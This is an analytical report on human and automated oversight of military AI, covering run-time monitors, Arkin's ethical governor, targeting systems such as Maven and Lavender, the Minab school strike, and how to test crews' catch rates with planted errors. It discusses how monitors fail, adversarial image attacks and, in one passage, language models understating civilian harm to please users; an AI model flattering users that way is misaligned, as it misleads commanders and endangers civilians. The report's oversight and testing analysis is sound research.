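The pilots also never had to take over in the 21 earlier missions. With so few flights, the true rate of necessary takeovers could still be as high as 13 per cent (95 per cent confidence). Because nobody had to intervene, the flights provide little evidence on how well a safety pilot catches an AI's errors. The test pilots were watching a single aircraft on short flights and expecting trouble, which is much easier than the watch officer's job. The programme did establish that a force can fly a learned controller in a dangerous setting if the controller has stated limits and there is an independent way to disconnect it. The tests have continued, and AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report that AI aboard the X-62A evaded a simulated missile.

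### Why a building is harder than the ground

Auto GCAS and the X-62A had to avoid physical states, such as a collision with the ground. Instruments could measure how close the aircraft was to those states, and everyone involved agreed that they were bad. This gave them an advantage that had little to do with clever software.

Now suppose that AI software recommends a strike on a building it has labelled a command post, but the building is really a clinic.

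| What a monitor needs | Aircraft near the ground | Clinic labelled as a command post |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement of the danger | Height, speed and a terrain map | Sensors record a roof, vehicles and radio signals, but not civilian status |
| An agreed forbidden state | Contact with the ground | An unlawful attack, on which lawyers may disagree |
| A safe backup | Pull up | Hold fire, unless the delay puts someone else in danger |
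| A way to confirm success | A flight recording | An investigation of who was using the building |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a statement on autonomous weapons. Some objects become lawful targets only because of how people use or intend to use them. Recognising them depends on details of the situation that a general target profile captures poorly. Judging whether a person is a lawful target is even harder, because a person's status and protection can change rapidly before a strike.

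A designer could add a second AI system that estimates whether the building is civilian. But it would probably use the same images and might have learned from similar data, so it would often make the same mistake. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) describes how biased assumptions about enemy traits can make software misidentify civilians as threats. A second program built on the same assumptions would confirm the error. Similarly, in the 2003 Patriot case, a monitor fed by the same interfering radars would have received the same false ballistic missile track.

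Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, objects to the claim that autonomous weapons violate the law because they can't reliably tell lawful from protected targets. He thinks critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, which forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. If the duty falls on the people who order the attack, a weapon that can't recognise a clinic might still be lawful when they have good reason to know what it will hit. That may answer the legal objection, but the weapon would still have no monitor to stop it if those people were wrong about the building.

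Some rules about targets do resemble the rule about the ground. A monitor can block any strike within a set distance of a listed hospital, because it only has to compare coordinates. Its reliability depends on the accuracy of the list and the weapon's navigation. A monitor could also compare what a crew believes with what the sensors measured. Aboard Vincennes, such a check could have warned the crew that the aircraft was climbing while they were reporting a descent. It couldn't have established that the aircraft was an airliner, because a bomber could also have been climbing.

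### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build a monitor that checks whether an attack would be lawful. His "ethical governor" sits between a robot's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes to fire, the governor converts sensor data, maps and orders into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compares these with prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the robot doesn't fire.

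If none applies, the governor checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack, and blocks the shot if they don't. It then searches for the weapon and release point that would hit the target with the least harm to civilians. If the expected harm is still too great relative to the target's military importance, it blocks the shot.

Arkin's group demonstrated this in simulation. A drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stopped the attack because they were in a cemetery. In another run, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. Those possible deaths were within the permitted level of harm. The developers had made up the weapon statistics and the permitted levels for the demonstration.

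The governor relies on correct identification of the target as an input. Arkin called this a major assumption and believed that machines would eventually be able to identify targets correctly despite the confusion of war. In the example of the clinic, though, the target was misidentified. Unless the clinic appeared on the governor's map, the governor would apply its rules correctly but treat the clinic as a command post.

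*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises on responsibility before a mission, and discusses what should happen when an operator overrides the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that an override would send a message to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. That seems a weaker safeguard than Auto GCAS has, because a pilot who turns off Auto GCAS risks his own life, while an operator who overrides the governor mostly risks other people's. Arkin also said he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design, and that researchers in his position get little or no feedback.

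### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think that the governor is designed to do too much. They argue that software that weighs military importance against civilian harm has to interpret many inputs and resolve conflicts between them, and may introduce fatal errors of its own. They propose "minimally-just AI", which aborts a strike if it unexpectedly detects a protected site, a signal of surrender or a protected symbol such as a red cross. People still select the target in the usual way, and the AI never decides that an attack is right.

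This is closer to run-time assurance, since the forbidden conditions are few and mostly visible. One objection is that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a crime under the laws of war, and that surveillance could be used to check such markings against the Red Cross's own records. Their weapon also responds only to *unexpected* symbols, so planners who know that a marking is false can still order the strike. However, this also removes the protection from a real red cross that planners wrongly dismiss as false.

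Another objection is that small changes to an image can fool a neural network. In one experiment, researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and a network classified every one as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Galliott and Scholz reply that a second team's system, which first had to find the sign in the scene, recognised it every time. They suspect that the original result depended on cropping the images by hand, but accept that the question needs more research. They also want to publish the data and algorithms so that others can test them under realistic conditions. Publication would probably expose weaknesses sooner, but an enemy could also study the material.

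The proposal's main limitation is that most civilian buildings carry no protected symbol. A red cross on the clinic's roof might save it, but an apartment building labelled as a command post would get no protection unless somebody had already listed it. The weapon also needs a safe way to abort, because a missile that abandons its target still has to come down somewhere, whereas an F-16 that pulls up can keep flying. Galliott and Scholz present only a concept, with no measured rate of false aborts. Experience with Auto GCAS suggests that forces may switch the function off if that rate is too high.

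A monitor that blocks some wrong strikes may also make the officer less careful, so that more wrong strikes get through than without it. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the officer catches 60 per cent of them, so eight get through. If a monitor blocks a quarter of the errors that the officer misses, six get through. But if the officer assumes that anything the monitor lets pass must be lawful, and the catch rate falls to 40 per cent, nine get through. In this example, the monitor reduces the number of errors that get through only if the officer's catch rate stays above about 47 per cent. A force that adds a monitor should therefore measure its officers' catch rate again with the monitor switched on.

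## AI decision-support systems in military service since 2017

American, Israeli and Ukrainian forces already use software that recommends buildings, vehicles or people to attack, so errors such as labelling a clinic as a command post are a practical problem. Officials talk fairly openly about what this software does, but much of what is known about the people who check its recommendations comes from unnamed sources. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) review the public accounts and warn that without privileged access it is difficult to tell what part a system played in any particular strike.

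### Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed more than its analysts could watch. By 2019 the footage from the Middle East totalled more than four million hours. Maven's programs search video for objects they have learned to recognise from labelled images. By the end of 2017 they were supporting units fighting the Islamic State.

The US company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) relays a description of it by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and drafts courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Commanders used to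 consult eight or nine separate systems for this.

In late 2024 Maven also incorporated Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic. Klare writes that commanders can use the two together to list targets and rank them by importance. The New York Times (2026), however, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other AI companies.

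American officials consistently say that people make the decisions. In February 2024 US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. According to Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian casualties, the US military had never before said this publicly about individual strikes. Moore told Bloomberg that a person checked every step involving AI. She also said that the software Central Command had tried for proposing attack plans and weapons frequently did worse than people.

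The Pentagon has not published how long those checks take. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a Georgetown University study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, gives some indication. With Maven, about 20 people could do targeting work that took more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target, or less if two people had to check the same one. That figure is calculated from a goal, not from measured review times, and the staff could have studied some of the targets beforehand.

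The published accuracy figures for Maven are old. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Frank Whitworth, who directed the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, claimed that the agency's models matched or exceeded human performance. Both claims could be true of different models or images, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the test conditions. Neither claim covers how often an analyst working with Maven catches its errors.

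### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used a program called Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that Gospel had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza. He said intelligence staff had previously produced about 50 a year.

The military has said that an analyst reviews Gospel's recommendations, and that the aim is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. The match rate is a poor measure of supervision, because analysts who approved everything unread would reach 100 per cent, while analysts who identified each target independently might reach only 95 per cent even with good software.

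Lavender rates people instead of buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's population, such as phone contacts and chat group membership, to rate how likely each person was to belong to an armed group. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. An officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

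The same officers said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. Checking for a man's voice would catch a wrong label only when the person was a woman. It would miss a male police officer with a similar pattern of contacts, or a man using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

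The Israeli military disputes this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify or predict who is a militant, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a database that rates people comes close to making predictions about them. But the two accounts of the review can't both be right, because 20 seconds is too short to verify a target independently. Neither side has published records that would settle the dispute.

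### Ukrainian software

Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, puts drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from troops on a shared map. A recognition program called Avengers searches the video for Russian vehicles. The Ukrainian defence ministry has said Avengers finds about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, detects about 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in view, and takes 2.2 seconds for each. Ukrainian personnel then decide what to attack, but the ministry has not said how long they take or how many detections they reject.

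Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ministry's higher figure, which may cover only vehicles that a person could also see. The share of targets found is also a different measure from Maven's 60 per cent, because it doesn't count false alarms, such as tractors marked as tanks.

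Some Ukrainian attack drones use recognition software in the last part of their flight. The operator selects a target on the screen, and the drone steers itself the remaining distance, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If jamming has cut the link, though, the operator cannot call off the attack after selecting the target, even if they notice a second later that the truck they chose is an ambulance.

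| System | What goes in | What comes out | Human step and time | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Radar, imagery, communications | Target lists, units, weapons | Staff and commanders, according to officials; no time published | About 60%, against 84% for analysts (Pentagon data, 2024) |
| Gospel | Intelligence on structures | Buildings to attack | An analyst, according to the military; no time published | None |
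| Lavender | Phone and other surveillance data | Ratings of people | About 20 seconds, according to unnamed officers; the military disputes their account | About 90% (unnamed officers, 2024) |
| Avengers, within Delta | Drone and camera video | Detected vehicles | Military personnel; no time published | About 70% of visible equipment found (defence ministry) |

### Plans by machines and plans by officers

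In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials that compared software with officers on the same task, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, worked on simulated problems with and without software from several companies.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the programme, gave the first public figures in September 2025. He said the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in about 16 minutes. But he added that not all of the software's plans were workable. Some did not account for conditions that an officer would consider, such as whether the weather would block a sensor's view.

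The Air Force's own releases were more favourable. According to one, the software offered 30 times as many options as teams without it and made no more errors than people. According to another, on a later trial, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people produced in about 19 minutes.

The general and the releases may describe different trials and software versions, so the later figures could reflect real improvement. But 97 per cent is the best entrant's score, which will be higher than the typical entrant's and may be partly luck. The human score of 48 per cent is also surprisingly low for trained battle managers, who may have been unfamiliar with the problems or with the judges' scoring. The releases don't give enough detail to tell.

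The trials did not measure how often officers reject the software's bad plans, which is the most important comparison for supervision. Thirty times as many options as three is 90 plans, and an officer who spent one minute on each would need an hour and a half, much longer than the 16 minutes people took to write their own. In practice the officer would probably read only the top few, so the ranking would determine which plans a human saw.

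### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and other counts reach 175. American forces used Maven to help them attack more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike as of November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Advisers to the defense secretary told staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). Officially the investigation continues, and Central Command declined to say whether AI played a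 role when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked in March. The known findings therefore come from unnamed officials.

The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images indicate that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed that listing into Maven with many others, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day.

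The sources disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts maintaining the target list. These sources thought AI might have prevented the strike, because a closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school.

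The officials in Bloomberg's September account had worked on the inquiry. They agreed about the outdated listing but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

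People made the original error and failed to correct it for years. This evidence does not show that AI chose the school by itself, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point. But the later and better-placed sources list over-reliance on the software among several causes. If they are right, automation bias played a part, because staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the listing had been checked.

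Speed and staff cuts also mattered. People involved in the inquiry said Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have prompted a warning.

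A rough calculation suggests that the number of targets did not make careful review impossible. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which would take one person more than 12 weeks but 63 people only one eight-hour shift. Planners also had advance notice, because the school was on a list prepared beforehand. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have looked over such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and would have requested a computer comparison of old and new images if they noticed an anomaly. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so for Minab.

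After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how often it raised false alarms. A simpler safeguard would be a run-time monitor that blocks any target whose listing nobody has compared with a recent image. A program can read the date of the last comparison, unlike a target's civilian status. The rule would have forced someone to look at the school again, though that person would still have had to notice the playground in the image.

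### Agents and the 2026 targeting doctrine

While the inquiry was under way, the Pentagon planned for more automation. In its unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, it expects AI to start actions while people monitor it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns forces against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It says AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but supplies none. It provides for AI to compare target data from several sources to check that they agree. Such a comparison might have exposed the error at Minab, but only if the software could have read the analyst's 2019 note in the other system or analyzed new images.

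In June 2026 the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, a set of connected software agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. In Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, the project's scope ran from campaign planning to the execution of attacks. Stanley said it would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". A Pentagon official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The announcement, as Bloomberg reported it, included no method for measuring whether people were supervising the agents effectively.

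Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example of such a system in *AI Decision Support Systems*. AI agents combine intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. When a target prepares to move, an analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already nearby. The available bomb has a larger blast radius, so the agents revise the estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh it against the risk that the target escapes.

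This division of work seems reasonable, but the people at the end of the process are judging a trade-off between numbers they have no time to recalculate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that language models may give users the answer they seem to want, for example by understating civilian harm. Researchers have seen this behaviour in experiments, but there is no public evidence of it in military use. If it did occur, a commander could reason correctly from the understated estimate and still approve an unlawful attack.

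### What the use of these systems has not measured

Militaries have gained experience with AI decision-support systems unusually quickly. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days of the campaign. But nobody has published how often human reviewers catch errors made by Maven, Gospel, Lavender or Delta. The published accuracy figures are for the software alone, and the speed figures mostly measure how quickly it produces recommendations.

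The Minab case suggests that staff form their own ideas of what a system checks, and that these can differ from what its supplier promises. A display could reduce this confusion by showing when someone last verified each listing, and training could include plainly outdated listings that the software has passed. The reported 20-second reviews, if accurate, suggest that an armed force can require human review yet make it nearly worthless by setting too fast a pace.

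Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the AI's answer afterward. A force that doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

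Classified records could change this picture considerably. Maven may well log who opened each recommendation, for how long, and what they decided. If staff rejected a third of the recommendations after reading them for ten minutes, it would be hard to argue that they were rubber-stamping. The logs might equally record median review times of a few seconds. The services may also have run secret tests with planted errors, in which case they know more than outsiders do.

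Logs alone would still not be enough to calculate a catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that staff reject, because someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff approved 13,000 targets and rejected 1,000. Investigators examine a random 600 of the approved targets and find that six, or 1 per cent, were wrong, which implies about 130 wrong approvals. They also examine all the rejected targets and find that 400 were wrong. Staff therefore caught 400 of about 530 errors, a catch rate of roughly 75 per cent. Because the sample contained only six wrong approvals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59 to 89 per cent.

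An armed force could do this without new technology. Rejected targets would be easier to investigate because the buildings are still standing. Struck sites in enemy territory would be much harder, and the force would have to count its own mistakes honestly. Congress is considering bills that would require the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report, and the House version sets a deadline of 30 days after the report is completed. The report may explain why nobody caught that one error, but it can't show how many other errors were missed.

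## Testing the operator and the machine together

Testers can measure how often a crew catches the machine's errors by planting wrong recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the crew rejects. A force can also measure this by auditing its own strikes, but only after the missed errors have done their damage.

A test of the software alone can't supply this figure. Engineers can run an aircraft-identification program on 100,000 recorded radar tracks overnight and count its wrong labels, but they learn nothing about what an officer would do with those labels. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes more generally that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

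Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, compare software that is right 95 per cent of the time with software that is right 90 per cent of the time. The first may be less reliable in use if people struggle to correct its errors. Suppose officers catch 20 per cent of the first program's errors and 70 per cent of the second's. They would then miss four wrong labels in every 100 with the first program and three with the second.

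### Crews, workload and planted errors

Testers need crews like those who will use the system. A developer's engineers know where the software is weak, and a hand-picked crew will probably catch more errors than an ordinary one. The test should also resemble a real watch, with long quiet stretches, sudden bursts of tracks and at least one change of crew.

Testers should plant errors that the software really makes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes search programs that find situations in which a model fails by using the result of each trial to choose the next input. Testers could show crews those failures. They should also plant faults that raise no alert, such as a friend-or-foe receiver that stops working, or they will measure errors of commission and miss errors of omission.

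Suppose, in an invented example, that 30 crews each judge 100 "hostile" labels, two of which are wrong. Of the 60 wrong labels, the crews reject 48 in time and five after the missile has left, and they approve seven. The catch rate is 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent, which excludes the late rejections because they save nobody. If the crews also reject 88 of the 2,940 correct labels, their rate of wrongful refusals is about 3 per cent.

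Testers have to report both rates, since a crew could catch every error by rejecting everything. The guidebook describes a similar problem with developers. If a contractor's reward for a chemical-weapon detector depends on detecting attacks, the contractor may train it to raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it.

The share of rejections made before the deadline is a more useful measure than the average time to intervene. If an officer rejects nine wrong labels in 10 seconds each and a tenth label in 90 seconds, the average is 18 seconds. That looks safe against a one-minute deadline, even though the officer missed it once.

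Testers can measure recovery from failure separately by switching the software off in the middle of a watch and recording how long the crew takes to identify aircraft by hand as accurately as a crew that never had the software. Laboratory evidence suggests that recovery will take longer the more of the work the software had been doing. Crews should also work through some scenarios without the software from the start, because a force can't otherwise tell whether the crew and software together do better than either one alone.

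### The Pentagon's 2024 framework

The most detailed American guidance on such tests comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which in May 2024 announced four frameworks for testing AI (CDAO 2024). Three cover the model, its integration with other hardware and software, and operational testing, which means testing under realistic mission conditions. The fourth covers human-systems integration, or whether people can use the system efficiently, effectively and safely.

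The Department of Defense's guidebook summarises the fourth framework as 13 concepts, arranged by the four steps of the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making that many officers learn. The last column applies each concept to the watch officer.

| Concept | What testers should do | For the watch officer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | Check whether users can predict the system's behaviour | Ask how the software will label a silent, descending aircraft |
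| Boundary awareness | Check what users know about its limits | Ask which kinds of track it confuses |
| Situational awareness | Measure it by more than users' own reports | Freeze the screen and ask for each aircraft's altitude |
| Objectivity of information | Compare its accuracy and uncertainty with what users need | Check whether labels scored at 94 per cent are right that often |
| Utility of information | Test whether it helps users complete the task | Remove the altitude trend and see whether catch rates fall |
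| Interpretability of information | Test whether users understand it during workload spikes | Show thirty tracks at once |
| Explainable AI | Measure how explanations affect decisions and missions | Compare catch rates with and without explanations |
| Trust and reliance | Compare trust with the system's performance in varied conditions | See whether officers rely on it less where it errs more |
| Emergence | Run free-play tests and follow up unexpected behaviour | Let crews and "enemy" pilots leave the script |
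| Workload | Measure normal and abnormal workload | Run a quiet watch and a mass attack |
| Function allocation | Have the developer's programme submit its division of tasks for evaluation | State who checks the flight schedule |
| Usability | Test parts during development and the whole system in operational tests | Time the reject button, then the full decision |
| Training quality | Assess it on representative users | Use ordinary watch crews |

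This list is sensible, and parts of it address problems that Patriot and Aegis crews had. Hawley found that tests of new Patriot software went wrong especially when they departed from the script, which is a good reason to include free play. For training quality, the framework rules out testing with engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

None of the 13 actions has a pass mark. A tester measuring situational awareness during a mass attack might report that officers knew the altitude of 60 per cent of the aircraft, but the list doesn't define an acceptable percentage. CDAO also found no ready-made measurements for explainable AI or emergence, and several other concepts still need new survey scales. The advice on situational awareness is that a test strategy should commit to measures beyond self-report only if the programme will provide adequate resources. That is realistic, but it also lets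 a programme that is short of money skip those measures.

The catch rate isn't among the 13 concepts either. The nearest is trust and reliance, where the goal is "calibrated" trust, meaning that users rely on the system as much as its performance justifies. Depending on how testers measure calibration, an officer can appear perfectly calibrated while catching almost none of the system's errors. For example, suppose 980 of 1,000 labels are correct and the officer approves 980. If the officer picked the 20 rejections at random, they would include, on average, fewer than one of the 20 wrong labels.

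There is a case for leaving out a universal pass mark, because the catch rate a force needs depends on how often the software errs, how much harm an error does and whether a monitor backs up the officer. But the framework could have asked each programme to set its own pass mark before the test. A programme that sets it after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one the system has already met.

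### What the later manual and guidebooks add

Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a test policy briefing by CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore has more authority than the framework. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

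The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. They must also evaluate users' ability to "recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour to prevent unintended outcomes, which comes close to requiring them to measure a catch rate.

But each test agency defines its own criteria for an adequate test. The manual's example criteria concern data, such as how much the test data differ from the training data and how well they represent the operating environment. None sets a minimum number of crews or planted errors, so an agency might meet the requirement with a few crews and a questionnaire.

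The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. This seems to exclude the language model that the Pentagon had connected to Maven a few weeks earlier.

The February 2025 guidebook is for developmental tests, which engineers run while they can still change the design. Test teams should expect to need evidence that operational personnel can identify and promptly stop unintended behaviour. The guidebook also covers run-time assurance with a person as the backup controller, where testers should check for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. A software backup has none of these problems, so when the backup is a person, engineers need to verify that person's performance as well as the switch.

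According to the same guidebook, the ability to assess the quality of a human-machine team is new and incomplete. It also notes that testers can evaluate the human side of a plan before anyone has chosen a model. For example, they can do the arithmetic for the watch officer's minute without any AI. The Department of Defense (2025) followed in September with a separate guidebook on autonomous systems.

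### The National Academies and the Seoul panel

The Air Force asked for an outside review of its testing before most of this guidance existed. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force tested AI with ad hoc procedures and had no "standard and repeatable process" for choosing and assessing measures of how well people and systems work together. The committee thought Air Force testers were especially good at assessing how pilots interact with their aircraft but neglected important aspects of AI interfaces.

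The Air Force's strong tradition of testing people and machines together had not carried over well to AI. One likely reason is that an aircraft's behaviour changes fairly smoothly with speed and height, which may not be true of an AI system. The committee also found that researchers did not yet understand well how enemy attacks on an AI model affect the people working with it. Tests that include only accidental software errors would miss these effects.

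The committee found no formal Pentagon-wide guidance on testing AI, but that part of the report is now out of date, at least on paper, because the manual provides such guidance. The finding about a repeatable process for measuring people and systems together is harder to dismiss, since the February 2025 guidebook still describes the assessment of human-machine teams as incomplete.

In September 2024, a panel at a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul discussed the same problem. David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, said that many systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check this assumption effectively. He said they also often ignore the possibility that the person will overrule the machine when it is right. Michael Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, wanted testers to examine users' training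 and understanding of the system, and to test again whenever the conditions of use change, in the theatre of war if necessary.

Manoj Harjani, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, expected politics to interfere because states may care more about who wrote a testing standard than about what it contains, and the practices a military adopts may depend on which internal group wins the argument.

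Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing. More than half agreed that human-centred testing means trying out a system with human operators, in its intended context, before it is used. But more rejected than accepted the statement that it means measuring human performance. Those who rejected it may have wanted to avoid judging the operator, but nobody can calculate a catch rate without recording what operators do.

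### How many trials a rare failure needs

One of the panel's main worries is the small number of people available for tests. Testers can run software on a huge number of cases, but Helmer and colleagues expect at best tens of human participants for most systems.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

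(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a single failure.

Thirty crews could run 100 trials each, but those trials wouldn't be independent. A crew that trusts the software too much will do so all day, so its hundredth trial reveals less than the first trial of a new crew. If *k* crews run *m* trials each, and results within a crew have a correlation of ρ, the trials are worth roughly

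k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 3,000 trials are worth about 504. The upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

| Crews | Trials per crew | Total trials | Worth about | Upper bound if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,069 | 0.15% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 504 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 589 | 0.5% |
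| 179 | 100 | 17,900 | 3,008 | 0.1% |

Having the same 30 crews work ten times as long hardly helps, because however many trials they run, the results give no more information than 30 ÷ 0.05 = 600 independent trials would. Adding crews helps a great deal, but experienced crews are scarce and busy.

This is an approximation, because statisticians use the correction mainly to adjust the precision of averages, and it is less accurate when a test produces no failures. The correlation of 0.05 is also an assumption, and real crews may differ from one another by more or less than it implies.

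The software adds a greater uncertainty, because the formula assumes that test cases resemble those in service. Aircraft testers can try a few speeds and estimate the results in between, and they know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. Usually no theory predicts where a machine-learned model will fail. According to the guidebook, its errors often follow no predictable distribution, and conditions in which it performs acceptably can be very close to conditions in which it doesn't. Even 3,000 successes in one stretch of airspace may therefore be poor evidence of how the model will perform in the next.

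### What planted errors can save

Testers don't have to demonstrate the overall rate of wrong launches entirely through trials with people, because engineers can estimate the software's error rate from recordings. If at most 1 in 100 hostile labels is wrong and crews catch 90 per cent of the errors, at most 1 in 1,000 hostile labels leads to a wrong launch.

Thirty crews are enough to support that 90 per cent if each crew is shown one planted error and every crew catches its error, because 3 ÷ 30 is 10 per cent. Testers needn't correct for correlation within a crew, since each crew contributes only one error. If they hide each error among 99 correct labels and show one label a minute, each crew's test takes an hour and 40 minutes.

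Testing crews against a stricter pass mark, such as a catch rate of 95 per cent, requires 59 independent planted errors if they catch them all, 93 if they miss one and 124 if they miss two. Crews with a true catch rate of 98 per cent would catch all 59 only about 30 per cent of the time, so a force should plan for the larger numbers.

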